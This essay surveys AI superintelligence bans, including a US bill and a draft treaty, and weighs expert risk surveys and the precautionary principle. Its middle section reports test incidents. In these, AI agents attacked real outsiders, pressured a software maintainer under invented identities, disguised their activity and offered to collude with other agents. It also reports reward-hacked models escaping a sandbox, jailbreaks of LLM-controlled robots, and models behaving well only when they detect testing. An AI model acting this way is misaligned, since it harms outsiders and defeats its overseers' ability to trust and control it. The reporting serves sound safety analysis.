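In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no leading laboratory paused. The institute also said governments should step in if the laboratories would not stop, according to the extract in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill on data centres.

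The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 replaced the six months with two conditions that might take decades to meet: scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it, as did tens of thousands of other people. The statement covers systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. It has no threshold for training runs and no list of forbidden research, which made it easy to sign but also means that a researcher working on better training methods could sign it and continue that work.

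Politicians have since tried to write such a ban into law. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Philip Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead the effort, as it helped negotiate treaties against chemical weapons and land mines. Those treaties, however, covered existing weapons whose effects everyone could see.

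The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It has three layers:

- a permanent ban on superintelligence;
- a ban on any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits;
- a temporary pause on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules.

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it.

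The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many existing models arguably fit that description. The bill as introduced required a system to exceed human performance across most domains or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This definition is narrower, but people could still argue over whether "human performance" means that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field.

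For engineers, the list of precursor traits probably matters more. It includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, hack into computers, modify the system's own functions, and automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that this last trait would outlaw models already in use, and notes that the sponsors themselves said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Sanders and Casar may not mind, since Casar wants to immediately stop AI from developing new AI. But he has also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which leaves it unclear whether a company could keep using an ordinary AI office assistant that can write research code.

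Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", losing its right to exist. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In general, someone acts recklessly by knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Since leading models have already deceived people in tests, almost any engineer who trains one knows there is a risk that the next will have a listed trait.

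Some of the engineers the bill would restrain support it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, as saying that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, shares their worry but did not endorse it. He praised the sponsors and called for "a more measured approach".

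Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, accepts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a pause of several years may be necessary. But he objects to making the ban permanent and to the United States acting alone, because he expects a permanent ban in one country to leave that country behind. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre would let companies build more capable systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control those systems. His wording is closer to the institute's own statement than the bill is. It would also give companies a reason to pay for safety research, whereas under the bill even a company that solved the control problem would need Congress to change the law.

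The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal in September. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with majorities among Democrats (72%), independents and third-party voters (70%) and Republicans (63%). The proposal combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the poll cannot show how many people would accept the ban alone, but it suggests that public support for the idea is less partisan than its sponsorship. The bill is in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January. Casar has since talked of a "skinny bill" covering only AI systems that improve themselves, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

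### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement for countries to sign. The United States and China would lead a coalition and each hold a veto, and a technical body would run the system from day to day. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can check a training run against that definition in advance, so the draft limits the number of operations a run may use. If developers exceed the limits without authorisation, the coalition will assume they are trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

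| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report and no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ for a new model | Report beforehand, with code and data; US and Chinese inspectors approve in writing on site; only methods on an approved list |
| 10²² to 10²³ for further training of a model that predates the agreement | The same |
| Above 10²⁴ for a new model, or 10²³ for further training of an older one | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception |

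These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using those models, because many are freely available, but developers could not train them much further. Anyone who owned a connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

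Article VIII of the draft deals with research. It restricts work on four things:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- ways of spreading training over many sites or otherwise evading the limits;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- better designs for AI chips.

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and opened it to review. Prohibited work would have to stop, and countries could not fund, supervise, teach or publish it. So a professor who worked out, using only pen and paper, how to train a general-purpose model with a tenth of the computing power could not publish the method or explain it to students.

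Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to tell researchers where the limits are, punish violations and give people a secure place to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. Each country would choose its own penalties, as long as they were proportionate and strong enough to deter. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

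American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on closely related ones, track those people's employment, and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. It is unclear whether interviews could uncover a hidden project. They would burden even an engineer who had broken no rule, since she would have to answer to two governments for her past work. The draft also cites a gentler precedent, a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

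The ban would last until certain conditions were met, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might require several years of success in solving safety problems and strong protection against misuse. The draft is milder in this respect than the Sanders and Casar bill, but its limits on training and research are stricter.

### What an engineer could still build

Article VIII permits and encourages "robotics for specific tasks", as well as research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate models. An engineer could design a better gripper for a factory arm, teach a harvesting machine to recognise ripe strawberries, or build a robot that lifts patients out of bed. Most such work needs no general-purpose model. A company developing self-driving cars could apply for an exception, which might even let it train a model above the limit of 10²⁴ operations under supervision.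 Programmers could build products on existing chatbots and write new instructions for them, because the draft's restrictions on training methods do not cover techniques that leave the model unchanged.

The draft agreement would affect people who build armed robots less than people who design efficient chips. A walking robot that carries a rifle is built for a specific task, and the limits on training and research don't forbid it. A more efficient AI chip would probably never hurt anybody directly, but it would make a secret data centre easier to hide. The draft makes this distinction because its purpose is to prevent human extinction, and it leaves ordinary injuries and weapons to other laws. When Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned CBS News about "billions of superintelligent robots", he was worried about their intelligence rather than their number.

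### A general-purpose model in a household robot

The permission for specific tasks works less well for a robot meant to do everything around the house. Suppose a company wants to sell one that can cook, tidy, fix a dripping tap and learn any new chore from a video. The company plans to take a freely available general-purpose model that predates the agreement and train it further on recordings of people at work.

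This is further training of an older model, so it must stay below 10²³ operations. A run of that size would take about ten weeks on 16 H100s, the largest group that the company may keep outside a monitored facility. The run would pass 10²² operations after the first week, so the company would need inspectors' approval before starting and could use only listed methods.

It is harder to say whether the company may do the research. Research on household chores is application-specific, but the draft leaves such research unrestricted only if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A model that can watch someone repair a tap, work out why each step matters and do the same under a different sink has learned something about planning and physical causes. The company could use the same method to train a model for laboratory work or AI research. On the most natural reading, the draft would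 restrict a new method of this kind because of its effect on general capabilities, even though the company sells only robots. It would probably restrict LeCun's attempt to build systems that understand the physical world for the same reason.

The company could get around the problem in two ways. It could leave the general-purpose model unchanged, use it only to interpret spoken requests, and train small separate programs for cooking, tidying and plumbing. The robot would then do the chores it was built for and fail at others. Or the company could ask the technical body for an exemption. The body may exempt any activity its director considers safe, but either the United States or China could veto that decision.

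The Sanders and Casar bill might treat the same robot differently. The pause would not apply, because the company's training run is far below 10²⁵ operations. But the bill also forbids anyone to possess or deploy a system with a precursor trait. If the robot ran on a frontier model that could also automate AI research, the company would break the law by selling the laundry-folding robot, on Reason's reading of the bill.

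### Vague limits and strong powers

The household robot example shows that critics are partly right to call the draft vague. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. They keep it broad because a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to try to reach superintelligence by other methods. For doubtful cases, they rely on a permanent office that would answer researchers' questions and revise the boundaries as the field changed. Engineers could therefore ask before starting a project, which is an improvement on Joy's essay and on a criminal statute that a jury must interpret. But if waiting posed a security risk, the director of the technical body could change the limits of restricted research immediately, for up to 30 days. A student's thesis project could therefore become unlawful before she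 finished it.

Critics also fear that governments would abuse a register of AI researchers, control over the most powerful chips and authority to forbid lectures. Scher and colleagues admit that this could happen. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They also propose limiting the governments' powers by defining them narrowly, making their use transparent and sharing control between countries.

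This reply compares the ban with a future in which somebody can control superintelligence, while the main argument for the ban is that nobody will be able to. The reply and the argument are consistent if the point is that both outcomes are bad, but then the ban's own danger has to be weighed against each of them. Sharing control is also a weak safeguard when the two governments with vetoes have the most to gain from watching researchers. An American or Chinese engineer who thought her government was misusing the system could appeal only to a body that her government can overrule.

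Scher and colleagues let people keep running existing models because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would be more invasive. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). By "leading" the company meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CityNews that models have helped to build their successors for years and that attempts to let them do it alone had brought only minor improvements. Even so, a government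 that adopted the draft now would have to consider that a researcher who had stopped work, and whose interview revealed nothing, might have left a model to continue the project.

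## How likely it is that robots or AI systems will endanger humanity

Scher and colleagues would ban a whole line of research because they think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody yet knows whether the chance is above zero. The evidence is much better for some dangers than for others. Researchers have counted the deaths that factory robots cause, and armies openly use armed robots. But no AI system has endangered humanity as a whole, so anyone estimating the risk of losing control of AI has to reason from much smaller incidents and from what experts expect.

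### Robots that injure people

Factory robots have killed workers, though rarely. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths. Most involved a robot fixed in place that struck someone while moving under its own power. Factories usually fence off such robots, but the makers of humanoid robots want their robots to work among people.

Humanoids are too new to have a comparable record. Videos from 2025 show one made by the Chinese company Unitree lurching towards a festival crowd, and another thrashing about on a small crane while two men back away. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued the company for dismissing him after he had warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in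 a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his claims false. Even if he is right, his claims don't establish how often such robots will hit people.

Humanoids also make the standard safety measure for industrial robots, cutting the power, less reliable. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop may cause a machine as heavy as an adult to fall on someone nearby. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance.

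Language models add another source of error. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several models would approve various tasks for a robot. Every model approved at least one task that could seriously harm someone, such as taking away a person's mobility aid, though the models gave only written answers and did not control a robot. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues used deceptive prompts to make three robotic systems, including a robot dog, accept harmful commands. Both studies used models that are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about robots sold today. But the studies do show that a model can accept a dangerous order for a robot even though its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

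These harms stay local unless a fault or a hacker affects an enormous number of robots at once through the software they share, and nobody can switch them off. Companies have not yet built nearly enough humanoid robots for such a failure to threaten everyone.

### Armed robots already in use

Most attack drones in Ukraine have a human pilot. Some can lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch alone, which keeps them on course when jamming cuts the radio link. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters. The panel described the drones as able to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that one had selected any particular person as a target.

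Armed robots already kill people, and they will almost certainly do so with less supervision in the future. Several more things would have to happen for automated weapons to endanger humanity, for example by starting or speeding up a war between nuclear powers. Nobody has good data on how likely those things are.

### The incidents of July 2026

The best evidence about loss of control in present systems comes from tests that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models attacked real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

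In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and it left accounts and files that later agents found and used.

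The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the runs live.

AISI had made the attack easier. It had given the agents internet access, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and never told them not to attack outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it appear to the agent that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also attacked in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

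Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These fractions are poor estimates of how often either model would take such actions elsewhere, because the runs were not independent (later agents used what earlier ones had left behind) and no ordinary customer gets a model in this configuration. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them.

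AISI could not be certain when the agent realised that it was acting in the real world and that its victims were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. After somebody challenged its code, the agent considered continuing under a new identity. That looks like an attempt to hide something, but an agent that thought the whole exercise was fictional might have done the same.

Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents on 30 July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this happened because an outside firm's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so these cases are weaker evidence that a model will knowingly attack strangers. The company has given METR, a non-profit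 that evaluates AI systems, access to staff and transcripts for an independent investigation.

Human reviewers stopped the most serious attempt in the British case, but OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. The harm was still limited to an intrusion that people discovered and could deal with.

### From a test to a catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control, which are opportunity, propensity and capability, help to show how close these incidents came to it. The testers created much of the opportunity by leaving the internet open or the filters off. The propensity came from the models, some of which deceived and attacked people when given a hard task, though nobody had told them to. Their capability was mixed. They could plan an attack over many steps, but they left traces, and a careful volunteer could defeat the worst of them.

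The incidents show that AI systems can harm outsiders without a person directing them to, but not that any system had the goal of surviving or gaining power. AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence in solving the exercise, and notes that no agent tried to break out of the isolated environment or attack the institute's own systems. The difference in goals may not matter much to a victim, but it matters for a forecast because an agent whose only goal is to finish a task may stop when the task ends, whereas one whose goal is to keep running has a reason to resist shutdown.

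An experiment at Anthropic suggests how training can produce such behaviour. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that researchers trained a model in a setting where it could exploit weaknesses in its reward system. In later tests, the model broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task. Because the training rewarded cheating, the result doesn't show how often normally trained models would behave this way. But developers of frontier models also reward success at tasks, and they cannot always be sure that a model succeeded without cheating.

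It is uncertain whether stronger systems will behave better. A more capable agent might find legitimate solutions more often and have less reason to cheat, or it might fool the maintainer. Better results in a later test would not settle the question, because the models might have become better behaved through training, or better at recognising when someone is watching.

AISI has found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. This is somewhat reassuring, given how many people use AI systems every day, but ordinary use lacks the conditions that made the attacks possible in the tests. Internal use at companies that give their own agents broad access is closer to the test conditions, but outsiders see little of it.

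### Asking for a probability

The incidents are not enough to establish what stronger systems will do, so many people turn to expert opinion. They most often cite a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Aaron Scher of MIRI, speaking to TVW, summarised its median answer as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Each was assigned one of three versions of a question about the chance of AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version, and all versions covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

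The version that produced 10% asked about disaster caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. A broader version, which asked about disaster from AI advances of any kind, produced 5%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a disaster. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random groups this large should not differ so much if researchers had firm estimates in mind.

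The difference between the medians, 5% and 10%, also makes the answers look further apart than they were. In the narrower version 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and in the broader one 47% did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a shift of four percentage points in the share of respondents was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The more reliable finding is that between 41% and 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, whichever version they saw. Wording had a much larger effect on another question, about when machines would surpass people at everything. The forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about tasks, and by 2116 when it was about occupations.

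On a separate question, 68% of these researchers thought AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, yet nearly half of that 68% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those asked, 55% thought that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

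People with a proven record of forecasting gave lower estimates. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, 88 "superforecasters", so called because they had accurately predicted political and economic events, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among AI experts was 3%. The question covered only extinction and set a deadline, both of which should lower the estimates. Skill at predicting elections a year ahead may not carry over to an event with no precedent. Still, the two groups' answers to the same question differed roughly eightfold, and it is hard to say which group has the more relevant expertise.

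### Asking for the chief worry

A survey by University College London appears to contradict all this. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers collected from 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. They sorted 3,718 written replies to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into categories, and only 3.4% named existential risk.

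That figure is low partly because the replies were spread across many concerns. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, while misinformation had 8.8% and jobs 7.1%. Another 4.0% fell under "alignment and control", which covers whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control, and 1.0% fell under "disempowerment". Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure does not tell the full story because a larger group worried about control. But even if nobody was counted twice, adding "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" to the 3% would give a total of about 8%, so most researchers gave other answers.

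The UCL result shows what researchers worry about most, but it doesn't show that they think extinction is impossible, or even very unlikely. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as her chief worry, because it is already happening and she sees it every day.

O'Donovan and colleagues think this is the better question. They object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that 15% of the people it invited took part, compared with 4% for UCL, and that it did more to measure whether respondents differed from non-respondents. UCL reports a figure of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Its analysis used 4,260 of the 99,516 people invited, or about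 4%. Both surveys may therefore misrepresent the profession by an unknown amount.

The UCL survey also found that researchers who considered human-level AI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a concern (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not). Part of the disagreement about danger is therefore about whether the dangerous systems will exist at all. Researchers agreed more about responsibility, with two-thirds thinking that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects.

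### Both questions in one survey

The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers both kinds of question between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's incidents and Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 37.9% named misuse by people as the biggest risk of the next ten years, 28.2% named structural effects such as concentrated power, and 20.4% named misalignment, meaning that AI systems pursue goals their designers did not intend.

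Yet according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten of the same researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe this century. Only about 21 people named misalignment as the biggest risk, so at least half of that group must have named something else. Some may have been thinking of a catastrophe that people cause with AI, such as an engineered disease. The AI Impacts and UCL results can therefore both be true of the same profession.

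The survey is too small to support much more. Even if Cybernews had drawn the 103 people at random, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, stresses that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The total was 54.9% (39.2% would slow it and 15.7% would suspend it for a time), so the true share could easily be below half.

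The three surveys cannot show whether opinion has changed, because they used different wordings and reached different people. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster progress. In the UCL survey, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it (Tech Brew, 2025).

Another much-quoted result concerns a far smaller disaster than extinction. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 272 specialists in AI risk judged 24 kinds of danger. They thought that 18 of the 24 each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody takes further precautions. With cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping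 up?* adds that the experts were looking five years ahead and answered in several rounds, with anonymous feedback from the others between rounds.

The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. A million deaths would be horrific, but that is about one in 8,000 people worldwide, and a financial crash could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The study is therefore better evidence for ordinary regulation of AI than for a ban meant to prevent extinction.

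| Respondents | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 2,778 authors at leading AI venues | October 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 4,260 authors of AI papers | June–July 2024 | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% existential risk; 4.0% alignment and control |
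| 272 specialists in AI risk | Published June 2026 | Chance of over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar harm within five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | Biggest risk of the next ten years | 20.4% misalignment |
| The same 103 | October 2026 | Chance of an AI catastrophe this century | At least 10%, according to more than four in ten |

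### One researcher's estimate

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to a colleague's public resignation by writing that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* also quotes his reason, that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to find one. He rated the risk from existing models as low. Anthropic has not adopted his estimate.

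Hubinger sees unreleased models and failed safety experiments that outsiders do not, so his judgement that the problem is unsolved deserves weight. Any number he puts on the risk is much less secure, because it also depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive, whether anyone will deploy it before solving the problem, and how likely an uncontrolled system is to kill everyone. His position at Anthropic gives him less of an advantage in judging those questions.

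Other experts with similar access to the published evidence give very different figures. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and specialists about the risk that AI would cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others considered the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

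### Why sceptics discount the numbers

No one can estimate the risk of extinction by AI from past cases, as insurers do with house fires. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, complains that people often discuss that risk without quantifiable evidence. As Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports, she worries more about concrete engineering failures, such as somebody using unreliable AI models to operate nuclear systems. Her objection to the lack of evidence is sound, because a figure like 10% expresses a degree of belief and does not measure anything. But the same is true of a figure close to zero, so a sceptic who rejects Hubinger's number for lack of data cannot then rely on LeCun's confidence that there is nothing to fear.

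Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking for the probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. Phrasing does affect answers, since responses differed between the survey's own wordings. But respondents could answer zero, and a suggestive question alone probably doesn't explain why more than four in ten chose 10% or higher.

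Some critics suspect a commercial motive. The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested to the BBC that some warnings might be marketing as AI companies prepare to sell shares. Hubinger's statement does not fit this explanation well, since he said that his employer has no plan for the central problem. University researchers, who made up most of the UCL sample, also have less to gain from a company's share price. Selection bias probably causes more error than dishonesty. People who think AI may be catastrophic are more likely to specialize in AI risk, and people who think the idea is silly are more likely to ignore a survey about it.

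The surveys' medians run from 0.38% to 10%, and individual answers run from almost nothing to 80%, so the surveys cannot give a probability precise enough to use in a calculation. They can rule out the claim, sometimes made by one side, that only a few eccentrics fear extinction, and the claim, sometimes made by the other, that experts agree catastrophe is likely.

### What would change their minds

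Sceptics should become more worried if an agent attacked outsiders in ordinary use, while its safeguards were on and its task was solvable. They should worry even more if investigators discovered the attack by chance months later, because confidence in gradual correction depends on noticing failures early. Similar evidence has already changed some views. After the attack on Hugging Face, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they had underestimated dangers during development. The AZB reports that in August Anthropic still rated the risk from misaligned models as low, but with less confidence than before.

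It is harder to say what should reassure the pessimists. Hubinger already thinks present models pose little risk, so another quiet year with similar models would not count against his forecast. Clean test results would not reassure them much either if a dangerous model could recognise the tests. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would escape human control if it could. She also thinks such a model would behave well in tests nine times out of ten. A clean test should lower her estimate only to about 9%. If researchers instead had a way of examining a model's internal workings that exposed nine out of ten such models and raised no false alarms, a clean result should lower her estimate to about 1%.

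No such method exists yet, but testers could run a more modest check by comparing how often a model attacks when it shows signs of suspecting a test and when it shows none. If the attack rate in runs without suspicion stayed low, both in current models and in the next, more capable generation, pessimists would have reason to lower their estimates. Sceptics would have reason to raise theirs if models behaved well only when they suspected a test.

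## What precaution requires when the probability is disputed

Legislators must decide on limits for AI while forecasters disagree over whether the chance of extinction is nearer 0.4% or 10%. Many governments already have a rule for acting under this kind of doubt, the precautionary principle. It has a weak form that few people reject and a strong form that could stop much research.

### The weak form and the strong form

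Regulators once ignored signs that asbestos harmed the lungs because nobody had proved the connection, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites this as one of the experiences behind the precautionary principle. The standard text of the principle's weak form is the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

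The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes it. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that this form is not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

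Under the Rio text, an AI company could not defeat a 60-day waiting period just by pointing out that nobody has proved AI can escape human control. The government would still have to show that the threat was serious and the measure worth its cost. Under the Wingspread text, the company would have to show that its model was safe before training it. Nobody knows how to do that, so the Wingspread text would ban frontier models until somebody found a way. It would also apply to a robot that lifts patients out of bed, since a threat to one patient's health is enough to trigger it.

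The law professor Noah Sachs defends the strong form in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He values it because it makes firms research the risks of their own products. That works well for a chemical, which the maker can test in small amounts before selling any, but less well for a frontier model, because much of the evidence about what the model can do appears only after training.

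### Jonas and the worse forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear": when predictions about a technology conflict, the pessimistic ones should get more weight. He hoped fear would make people change course while they still had a choice. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his remark that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". Jonas thought it would therefore be unjust to mock the alarmists if things turned out well.

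Among the Nordic experts who answered Svenska Dagbladet, a follower of Jonas would lean towards the three professors who put the risk at 60% to 80%. This gives the most frightened people the most influence, and their predictions cannot be held against them if the disaster never happens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the objection that people who keep discounting the evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs and may do more harm than good. Some philosophers reply that only regulators should lean towards caution, because their job is to avoid harm, while scientists should keep looking for the truth. This protects the science but leaves open how cautious regulators should be. Regulators would also have to give extra weight to the worst forecasts about the effects of restrictions, such as that a worldwide ban would end in tyranny.

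### Risks on every side

The American law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form gives no guidance, because regulating, doing nothing and every step in between all create some risk, so the principle forbids all of them. A government might ban a model that could escape control because the company cannot prove that the model is harmless. But the government cannot prove that its ban is harmless either, since patients may die of diseases that the model would have helped to cure.

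Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle appeals to people because they overlook some risks. They feel losses more keenly than equal gains, assume that nature is kind, and fear whatever comes easily to mind. They also ignore how unlikely a disaster is and forget the side effects of regulation. Films have made robot revolts easy to picture, but nobody can picture the patient a delayed drug would have saved. The same habits can also make people underrate a danger from AI, since a disaster that has never happened may be hard to imagine as a real event.

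Sachs's reading avoids the paralysis because it puts the burden of proof on the firm rather than the regulator. The principle then gives a definite answer, but only by leaving out the patients.

### Preparing for the worst case

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed two narrower principles of precaution for the gravest harms. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

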